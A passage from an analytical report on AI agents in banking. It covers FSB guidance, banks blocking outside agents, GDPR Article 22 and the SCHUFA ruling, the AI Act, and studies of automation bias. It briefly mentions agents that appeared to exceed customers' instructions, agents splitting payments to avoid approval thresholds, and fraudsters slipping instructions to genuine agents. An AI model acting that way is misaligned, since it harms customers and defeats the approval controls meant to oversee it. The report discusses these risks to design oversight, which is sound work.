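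International guidance does not reserve the maker's role to people. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published as a draft on 10 June, comes from a body that coordinates national financial authorities and cannot bind anyone. Its twelve practices form a menu for banks, insurers and other financial firms. For agents that carry out transactions, especially with customers' money, the draft includes these controls:

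- human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value;
- no direct access for agents to payment systems, so that a person must carry out the payment;
- an audit trail of each agent's transactions.

The first of these assumes that agents will propose payments. The second goes further and removes the agent's command authority, so a person is the initiator under payments law, even though the agent may still have chosen the payee and the amount. The draft does not specify whether an agent may count as one of the two parties in "dual authorisation". If a firm interpreted it that way, only one person would review a large payment.

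A value threshold is also easy to avoid. If payments of $10,000 or more need approval, an agent can split a $45,000 payment into five payments of $9,000 and need no approval for any of them. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, such as when a supplier sends five invoices. To prevent it, the firm would have to apply the threshold to the total paid to each payee over a period.

The draft recommends approval for risky actions, but for highly autonomous systems it favours "human-in-command", in which people decide how much freedom the system has and set its boundaries. The reason, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, is that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. People cannot review every step, so other AI systems may have to do some of the monitoring. The FSB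 still wanted firms to look for rubber-stamping by investigating cases in which staff consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged.

### What the final guidance changed

The FSB published its final version on 15 October 2026, giving approval more weight than the draft did. The FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The FSB said it strengthened the recommendations on agents because of feedback on the draft and firms' growing interest in the technology.

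A risk-based trigger can catch payments that a value threshold would miss. A $300 payment to a supplier whose account number changed yesterday may need more attention than a $50,000 payroll run that has gone to the same employees every month for three years. As with a standing mandate, something has to detect the unusual case, and if the firm leaves this to the agent, the safeguard depends on the system it is supposed to restrain. Ordinary software outside the agent can check for a new account number, but it would have difficulty detecting a payment that is unusual in a way nobody has listed.

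The other notable change is in how firms should think of agents. The draft would have had firms adapt their human resources controls as the use of agents grew, and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version drops this phrase and says firms should instead recognise that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The final report, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), adds that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts.

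This weakens the argument that machines should be allowed to make proposals because a check good enough for a junior analyst's proposals is good enough for theirs. A bank that has watched a clerk enter payments correctly for a year has some reason to trust the clerk next month. A year of correct entries by an agent is weaker evidence if someone then connects the agent to a new database or rewrites its instructions. But this difference between agents and employees doesn't support barring agents from initiating transfers. The FSB's answer to it is more approval, and an agent has to propose something before it can seek approval for it.

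Respondents to the consultation had identified problems that approval does not solve. Stephen T, an independent respondent, asked for tested ways to deactivate agents, since the draft acknowledged that overriding or repairing an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible". Foveal Risk Advisory objected that the draft treated oversight as internal control, meaning how a firm monitors its own agents, and neglected what happens to a consumer's payment rights when an agent acts. The problem of payment rights was in the news within days of the final guidance, because the agents causing most concern at American banks did not belong to the banks.

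### Blocking outside agents, or making the customer answer for them

In September 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can browse, fill out forms and make purchases. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or act on them (Hong, 2026, *You don't want rogue agents*). Schwab, Citigroup and Wells Fargo announced their own positions within about a week. Hunton counts four outright blocks in its summary, but the details it gives show only three, because Wells Fargo did not impose one.

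| Firm | May an outside agent move money? | Who answers for what an agent does? |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No | The customer, under terms that take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Charles Schwab | No | No new term reported |
| Citigroup | No | No new term reported |
| Wells Fargo | Yes, though the bank may limit or end access at any time | The customer, under terms with an effective date of 24 November 2026 |

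Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that 10 to 20 times a week the firm blocks unauthorised agents that try to move clients' money. Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to a customer's account or transact on its digital platforms. JPMorgan also blocks agents, but both banks let software read some account data through open banking providers, companies such as Plaid that pass on the data with the customer's permission. Schwab is building connections that would let agents see information but not move money.

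Wells Fargo, by contrast, lets customers use agents at their own risk. Under its new terms, the bank treats every transaction an agent initiates as authorised by the customer and disclaims any duty to monitor what agents do.

JPMorgan is in both groups. It blocks agents, but under its new agreement, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does, and the bank will treat the agent's instructions as the customer's own. Having both rules makes sense if the bank expects some agents to get through, since an agent with a valid password is hard to detect. The authorisation rule determines who pays when the bank fails to detect one.

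These terms largely repeat the Electronic Fund Transfer Act's rule on customers who give others access to their accounts. Terms that go further may be unenforceable, because the Act does not let consumers waive the rights it gives them. If a criminal tricks a customer into giving a password to a fake agent, a clause that treats the transfer as the customer's own should not shift the loss to the customer. The terms will probably matter most when a criminal misleads a genuine agent, a case the law has not settled.

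The three blocks come closest of the rules here to an initiation bar. They cover a category of action, moving money, and apply even if the customer consents. A customer who would approve each payment in advance still cannot have Muse make it from a JPMorgan account. Wells Fargo's terms contain no such block, and neither do PSD2, AP2 and the FSB's guidance, which all let software start payments under some conditions.

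But the blocks are narrower than an initiation bar because they apply only to other companies' agents and do not cover proposals. An agent that can read a JPMorgan customer's balance can recommend moving $5,000 to a savings account elsewhere, draft the instructions and remind the customer every morning. The customer only has to make the transfer in the bank's own app. A formal bar would forbid that recommendation, but the banks could hardly enforce such a bar against a conversation on someone's phone.

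An EU bank would have limited freedom to turn away AI agents that initiate payments. PSD2 requires banks to accept payment orders from licensed payment initiation providers that have the customer's consent, and lets them refuse access only for objective reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent use. A bank could turn away an unlicensed agent that logs in with a password, but it would need evidence of such a problem before turning away a licensed company that uses an agent.

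### Security and cheap deposits

The banks cite security, which is a serious concern. A JPMorgan spokeswoman said the bank bars third parties from using customers' credentials "because it is not safe", according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. If an agent stores a customer's password, criminals can steal it from the agent. Hunton lists further dangers, including agents that exceed spending limits, fraudsters who slip instructions to a genuine agent, and malicious programs that impersonate one.

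There is less public evidence that agents have harmed bank customers. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Axios reported some outside agents had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, but that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Mon Guide Finance's *JPMorgan, Schwab, Citi* (2026) relies on the same Axios investigation, so it adds no independent support. Schwab's figure of 10 to 20 blocked attempts a week is small for a broker with millions of clients, and it counts attempts to move money rather than losses.

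The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while alternatives pay between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $10,000 in a checking account earns $10 a year and could earn $330 to $500 elsewhere. Most people don't bother to move the money, but an agent could do it automatically. Hunton cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. If that cost is the difference in interest, it corresponds to between $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion in deposits. Bank shares came under pressure in September, before the banks acted, as Muse topped the download charts, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026).

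JPMorgan is testing a tool of its own, Smart Cash, that forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to earn more interest, so it does not object to all software that moves customers' money. Smart Cash does something close to what the bank will not let an outside agent do. The bank could reply that it can test, limit and switch off Smart Cash but not Muse. It can also make sure that Smart Cash does not send deposits to a competitor.

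With a secure connection, an agent would not need the customer's password and could have its own identity, a spending limit and a way for the customer to cut it off. Meta is also developing a protocol called Poppy to signal when an agent is acting for a customer. Secure connections would address most of the objections to credential sharing. A bank concerned mainly with security would then start to allow small payments, perhaps to payees the customer had already approved, while a bank concerned mainly with deposits would keep refusing. JPMorgan says it is committed to secure connections for agents but has set no date for letting them act on accounts. Schwab's planned connections exclude moving money altogether. Concern about stolen passwords cannot explain that, but a broker might reasonably fear that an agent with a secure connection would still misread its instructions.

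A third possibility is that banks will let agents in for a fee. JPMorgan's 2025 dispute with Plaid over access to customer data ended in an agreement under which JPMorgan gets paid for access, as PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* recounts. Whether banks generally may charge for such access depends on a federal open banking rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is rewriting. Hunton expects that if the new rule approves a secure interface and allows reasonable fees, banks will have a legal basis and a financial incentive to let agents use that interface.

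On present evidence, security is enough to justify refusing agents that log in with a customer's password, even if the banks have other motives. Security is a weaker reason to refuse every payment made through a channel the bank itself controls, and the banks' interest in keeping deposits probably matters more there. In both cases, the banks have been deciding whose software may act on an account, which gives little support to the idea that a person must always initiate the transfer.

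## Data protection: when a machine's recommendation counts as the decision

Payments law deals with whoever gives an order to pay, while data protection law protects the person a decision is about, who may have no part in making it, such as a customer whose account the bank wants to close. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that machines make on their own, so it is the obvious place to look for a rule that a person must start the process.

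Article 22 of the GDPR does not bar a machine from initiating a decision if a person then really makes it. Whether the article applies depends on how much that person contributes to the outcome. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score could itself be the decision, even though a lender still had to accept or refuse the loan. So if a machine's output determines the outcome in practice, a person's later approval may not make the decision a human one.

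### The elements of Article 22

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right is a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if the person affected never objects. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled that point in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

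The GDPR does not define "decision", but its recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example and allow a "measure" to count too. Joint guidelines published by the national data protection authorities in 2018 treat cancelling a contract as a legal effect, so closing a bank account qualifies. Opening a due diligence review that the customer never notices probably doesn't, but freezing someone's salary for a week might.

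Most disputes are about the word "solely". Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply a machine's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took this approach in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not satisfied that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

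The guidelines also describe an automated process that produces what is in effect a recommendation. If a person reviews the recommendation and considers other factors before deciding, the decision is not solely automated. This example is hard to reconcile with the claim that data protection law requires human initiation, because the machine makes the proposal and the authorities accept this arrangement.

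Even a solely automated decision is lawful under one of three exceptions:

- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

None of these exceptions easily covers an automatic account closure. The guidelines interpret necessity narrowly, so a bank that could have an officer read the file would struggle to show that it needed to automate the decision. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if nobody can open an account without it. Legal authorisation is more promising because the recitals mention fraud monitoring, but the bank would need a specific law that includes safeguards. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions, and payments to a church or political party can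 reveal such data.

A bank that relies on contract or consent must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A person then gets involved after the decision, and only if the customer asks.

### The score that was already a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts from the group's past behaviour how likely the person is to repay a loan. After SCHUFA supplied negative information about a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete some that she said was wrong.

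SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was an automated decision under Article 22.

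By SCHUFA's account, OQ started the process herself by applying for a loan, the software supplied a score, and the lender decided. That arrangement would have satisfied even a formal bar on AI systems initiating actions.

The CJEU nevertheless found that all three conditions were met. It held that "decision" was broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. It found the processing solely automated because SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the Wiesbaden court's question described it as automated. The CJEU applied this condition to the production of the score and did not examine what the lender's staff did later. It found the effect significant because, on the Wiesbaden court's findings, the lender "draws strongly" on the score, and banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient.

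The CJEU then considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA could call its score a preparatory act and escape Article 22, however much the score affected people. SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation, since it had made no decision, and the lender could not give her one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court treated this as a gap in legal protection and a way around Article 22.

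The ruling made scoring of this kind unlawful unless an exception applied. The Wiesbaden court thought the only possible exception was a provision of German data protection law. It doubted that the provision was valid, since the provision regulated the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether it was valid. If it was not, SCHUFA would automatically breach the prohibition.

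### How strongly is "strongly"?

A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, found it less clear that a SCHUFA score was a decision than that the other conditions were met, and noted that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description to resolve the point. *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, published by Law360, concluded that human involvement at the banks made no difference if the banks followed the scores for almost all credit decisions. Neither the description nor the judgment sets a percentage above which a lender follows a score too closely.

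Choosing a percentage would not be easy. Suppose officers at two banks each see 100 accounts that an outside company's software has scored as high-risk, and each group closes 97 of them. At the first bank, the officers approve closures without investigating. At the second, they investigate every account and find that the software was right 97 times. The second group has done what the guidelines ask, but at both banks a high score almost always leads to closure.

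The figure is also easy to change. If the software sends the second bank 100 additional, weaker cases and the officers close 3 of them, the share of flagged accounts they close falls from 97% to 50%, even though they treat the original 100 customers as before. To determine whether the score had decided the matter, a court would have to look at what the officers read, how long they took and what would have changed their minds.

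For the debate over initiation, the most important feature of SCHUFA is that its test divides cases differently from a bar on machine proposals:

| | Officers nearly always follow the system | Officers often reach a different result |
|---|---|---|
| The system supplies only a score and an officer opens the case | A formal bar allows it, but Article 22 may treat the score as the decision | Both allow it |
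| The system proposes closure and an officer approves | A formal bar forbids it, and Article 22 may apply | A formal bar forbids it, but Article 22 allows it |

SCHUFA therefore supports one premise of the case for an initiation bar, that a person with formal authority to reject a recommendation can still have little influence over the outcome. It doesn't support the bar itself, because requiring the lender's officer to open the case would not have helped OQ if a low score still led the lender to refuse the loan. A lender whose officers gave real weight to other evidence could have kept receiving scores, and even recommendations.

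The judgment may also have less effect on a bank that uses its own software. The Court was concerned about circumvention in a case with three parties, and its ruling covers a score that an agency sends to someone else. A bank that scores its own customers knows how it did so and must itself give them any explanation they are owed. If its officers rubber-stamp the scores, courts can address that under the "solely" condition, as in Uber's case, without treating the score as a separate decision. A risk score bought from a vendor would be much closer to SCHUFA's.

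### A right to know why

A second case concerned the explanation that people can demand. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the assessment worked, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

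An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges that corresponded to each value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result could be enough. A bank could do this by giving the reversing conditions that Lumbroso wants systems to record, such as the address match in the money mule's case.

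A bank would not want to give an explanation that tells a money mule which address to avoid. A company that believes an explanation would disclose trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests in each case. Austria could not keep a rule that generally refused access whenever access would endanger a trade secret. Money-laundering law also generally bars a bank from telling customers that it has reported them to the authorities.

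The right to an explanation in this case applies only to solely automated decisions. If an officer genuinely reviews the closure, the customer generally cannot use that right or the Article 22 rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. An initiation bar that made closures truly human decisions would therefore take those customers outside these protections. A legislature could give the same rights to people who face human decisions, so this objection is not decisive. But a customer who has lost an account may care more about learning the reason than about whether a person or a machine first proposed closing it.

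### Matches that are mostly wrong

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the CJEU considered a system in which software takes the first step by selecting airline passengers, usually before any official has heard of them. Under the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive, airlines send booking data to a national unit, which compares it with databases and with criteria designed to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the national law implementing the directive.

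According to figures before the Court, staff who reviewed the software's matches from 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of every six people it flagged had been matched wrongly.

The directive already required staff to review each match individually by non-automated means, and prohibited authorities from making seriously harmful decisions based only on the automated result. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. National units must give their reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for reviewing matches and for checking that the software doesn't discriminate. The units must also document the reviews, and authorities that act on a match must prefer the result of the human review to the automated one.

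The evidence that people reject proposals is unusually good for this approval rule. The passenger units dismissed most of their matches, whereas the banks in SCHUFA followed a low score in almost all cases. Human review can make a real difference even when a machine selects whom to review, though it cannot undo the intrusion on the 500 people who are cleared.

The judgment goes further than an approval rule in one respect. The directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria, and the Court held that this excludes self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weights attached to them, without human intervention or review. Such a system cannot be used to produce matches, even if an officer would check every one. The Court was also concerned that it might be impossible to explain why an opaque system had picked out a particular passenger, which would make the match hard for the passenger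 to challenge. The effect on such software is close to an initiation bar. But the judgment doesn't require a person to take the first step, because ordinary software can still apply criteria that people have set in advance.

### What lawmakers are changing

The UK moved away from a general prohibition on 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. Companies may now generally make significant decisions by software alone if they inform the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The old prohibition remains for decisions that use sensitive data, unless an exception applies.

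The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision came from profiling. UK courts could therefore reason as the CJEU did in SCHUFA, although that judgment does not bind them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, had already said in its AI guidance that reviewers must weigh a recommendation, take additional factors into account and have the authority to go against it. Under the new law, a company that falls short of this standard has made an automated decision and owes the person the safeguards, but it has not necessarily done anything wrong.

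A British bank could therefore let its system close accounts under a standing mandate and have an officer review only the closures that customers contest. But the Act also creates a new legal ground for using personal data, "recognised legitimate interests", which includes preventing and detecting crime. A company that relies on this ground, even partly, for a significant decision may not make that decision solely by automated means. Whether the bank needs an officer involved before it closes an account may therefore depend on which legal ground it relies on.

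California's rules also depend on human involvement. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and companies already using it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules don't apply if a company's reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the company must notify people, explain the logic on request and usually let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

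California's rules will seldom apply to the closure of an ordinary bank account. Their definition of financial services expressly includes deposit and checking accounts, but the state's privacy law exempts personal information that falls under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs how financial institutions handle customer data.

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital laws. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement that such decisions are allowed on the same three grounds as now. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would remove the main obstacle to using the contract exception. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels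 office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, opposes the proposal as a departure from the general ban.

The proposal has met resistance. The member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In the European Parliament, a joint draft report in June largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. The GDPR changes that White describes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* concern matters such as pseudonymised data and AI training. Talks cannot start until Parliament also has a position, and the existing Article 22 stays in force in the meantime.

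### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system or decide not to use it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. A separate provision requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

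These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in the AI part of its omnibus package, adopted on 29 June 2026 according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses on the Act's list, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

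Article 14 provides for people to override or disregard a machine's output, which implies that the machine produces its output first. Its strictest provision covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. An organisation may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This is stricter than dual control usually is, because the machine does not count as one of the two people, but the process still begins with the machine's match.

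A prohibition elsewhere in the Act comes nearer to requiring that human suspicion come first. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned the use of AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, the risk that someone will commit a crime. AI may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Without such facts, a person's approval does not make the prediction lawful. The ban probably wouldn't affect the account-closure system, which relies on twelve actual transfers. It could apply if the bank scored customers on nationality, home address and debts and called the result a crime risk.

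Article 14's duty of human oversight probably wouldn't apply to that system either. It will apply to SCHUFA's scores, because the Act lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness as high-risk. But the Act excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and its list has no entry for banks' decisions to close accounts.

### Closing the account under each law

A more specific rule on the closure itself, in the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation of 2024, applies from 10 July 2027. It lets banks use automated processes and AI for decisions about customers, but requires "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to refuse to start or maintain a business relationship. The customer can also obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to any report to the authorities. This avoids the problem of human involvement removing the right to an explanation.

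None of the laws in the table requires a person to start the process. They differ in whether a person must take part in deciding the outcome or need only be available to review it.

| Law | What a person must do | May the bank's system close an account alone? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, if no exception applies | Take a real part in the outcome | No |
| GDPR Article 22, under the contract or consent exception | Review the decision if the customer asks | Yes |
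| EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, from July 2027 | Intervene meaningfully in the outcome | No |
| Passenger Name Record Directive | Review every match before anyone acts on it | Does not cover banks |
| UK data protection law | Usually, review the decision if the customer asks | Usually yes |
| California's rules | Hear an appeal, if the company uses one in place of an opt-out | Mostly exempt |
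| AI Act Article 14, from December 2027 | Be able to monitor and override the system | Probably not covered |

For an EU bank, having the officer open the case is therefore not necessarily the safest of the arrangements compared earlier. An officer who receives a proposed closure, reads the transfers, telephones the customer and sometimes decides on a payment cap instead has a good claim to have made the decision, and a stronger one than an officer who opens a closure case every time a score passes 0.97.

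### Agents that take many steps

The laws are harder to apply if the bank's system is an agent that works for hours before anyone sees a result. *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025) is a response to British regulators from UK Finance, a trade body for about 300 financial firms. UK Finance complains that firms do not know how much human oversight the rules require, or when. It sees a basic conflict between rules that require human involvement and agents whose purpose is to act without it. Like the FSB, it doubts that people can monitor every step, and it wants to explore supervision that focuses on outputs and outcomes.

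The complaint has some force under the GDPR because of the SCHUFA ruling. Suppose one agent scores a customer, a second uses the score to decide which transfers to retrieve, and a third writes the proposal that the officer reads. If the first score practically guarantees the proposal and the officer practically always accepts it, a court might treat the first score as the decision. Close supervision of the final output would then come too late. The Court has not ruled on a chain of agents inside one company, so a bank can only guess how far back in the chain a judge would place the decision.

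UK Finance wrote in November 2025, before the British reform took effect. UK firms now face less legal risk if an officer's involvement turns out not to be meaningful, because they can often still rely on the safeguards for automated decisions. An EU firm in the same position may have broken a prohibition.

Despite the uncertainty, UK Finance does not want new guidance on agents yet. It fears that regulators would write rules before they understood the technology, and prefers discussions and supervised trials. Regulators have nonetheless begun to publish their views. In its January 2026 report on agentic AI, the ICO holds organisations responsible for the agents they use and expects agents to increase the number of automated decisions. Spain's data protection authority, in guidance published in February 2026, also holds the organisation responsible and expects it to plan where people will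 intervene. The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The Commission thinks the Act's existing definitions cover them, according to the law firm Steptoe, and the duties depend on what an agent is used for.

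## Experiments on how people review what a machine proposes

Data protection law often depends on how much a reviewer contributes to a decision. The case for an initiation bar does too, because it assumes that people judge worse when they respond to a machine's proposal. Experiments can test that assumption by comparing people who review a machine's proposal with people who start from their own judgement. They can also compare how people respond to the same proposal from a machine and from another person, since a bar would still allow people to make proposals.

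Most of the experiments come from medicine, where experts can establish the right answer to each case in advance. A radiologist reading an X-ray that an AI system has marked is in roughly the same position as a compliance officer reviewing an account closure that an AI system has proposed.

### What wrong advice does to experts

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. In the bank, an officer might close an honest customer's account because the system proposed it, or overlook a money mule because the system raised no alarm. A formal bar targets the first error but does little about the second, since the officer still relies on the system to report the facts.

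The best-known estimate for expert work comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They thought a new AI product had suggested a rating for each one, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

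| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These very large drops compare the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. Measuring how much harm the wrong suggestions did would require knowing the same radiologists' accuracy without any suggestion.

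*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, had nine readers examine 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI and 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones. Each group accounts for only 30 of these readings per condition, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

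Current language models have the same effect on physicians, including those trained to question them. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, diagnosed six written cases with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That half scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians given flawed advice scored about 62% on the other three.

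In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimates shown to them. Their results improved overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned an estimate they had originally got right because of wrong AI advice. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. Under time pressure, these reversals were no more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

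Rosbach and colleagues also found that the AI's figure influenced experts' final estimates almost as much as their own earlier estimates did. They call this anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to information received early. But they also cite research in which it is generally rational to give half the weight to well-intentioned, independent advice. An officer who moves halfway towards a system's proposal may therefore be using it sensibly, and only the results can show whether the officer gave it the right weight.

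A proposal can also discourage people from admitting they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice withheld judgement less often, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. This is a particular danger for the bank, because the right response to an unclear file may be to call the customer before deciding.

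### Who goes first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied the order of human and machine judgement with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers, then saw the AI's and could revise their own.

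| | AI shown at the start | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| The same, for critical findings only | 67% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, where the correct answer is most certain. Answering first made people less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Across all findings, accuracy was 91% when people saw the AI's answer at the start, 90% when they gave a provisional answer first, and 94% for the AI alone. Giving a provisional answer did not noticeably lengthen the work, which averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups.

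Radiologists who had already given their own answer rarely changed it after seeing the AI's. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, equivalent to about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. Both sides of the dispute can cite this result, because people who keep their first answer avoid the AI's bad proposals but also miss its good ones.

Which effect matters more depends on how often the AI is right. In the table, showing the AI first gains two percentage points when it is right and loses four when it is wrong, so this order is better overall if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. But this treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake caused by wrong advice does ten times as much harm as one that good advice prevents, the AI must be right more than 95% of the time. These thresholds are rough because so few radiologists took part, but they explain why showing the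 AI first might suit routine payment checks but not account closures.

For critical findings, however, meaning those where the animal needed immediate care, the order made little difference to how often radiologists agreed with the AI's flags. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into these findings. If people already take more care over serious decisions, making them answer before they see the AI's output would help least with the kind of action an initiation bar would cover. But the researchers added this analysis after seeing the main results, and the result may not apply to an officer with a long queue, who has less time than a radiologist with one urgent X-ray.

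A later trial with a language model had results favourable to the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians up to six difficult written cases each and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Twenty-seven could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first answered with conventional resources such as medical databases, then pasted their answers into the system for a second opinion.

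Physicians who answered first without the AI averaged 75%, then 82% after its second opinion. Those who had the AI from the start averaged 85%. The gap between 82% and 85% could easily be chance (95% interval from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of the AI going first). But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16). The two groups hardly differed on questions about the evidence for each diagnosis, but those questions are less like an account closure than the questions about what to do.

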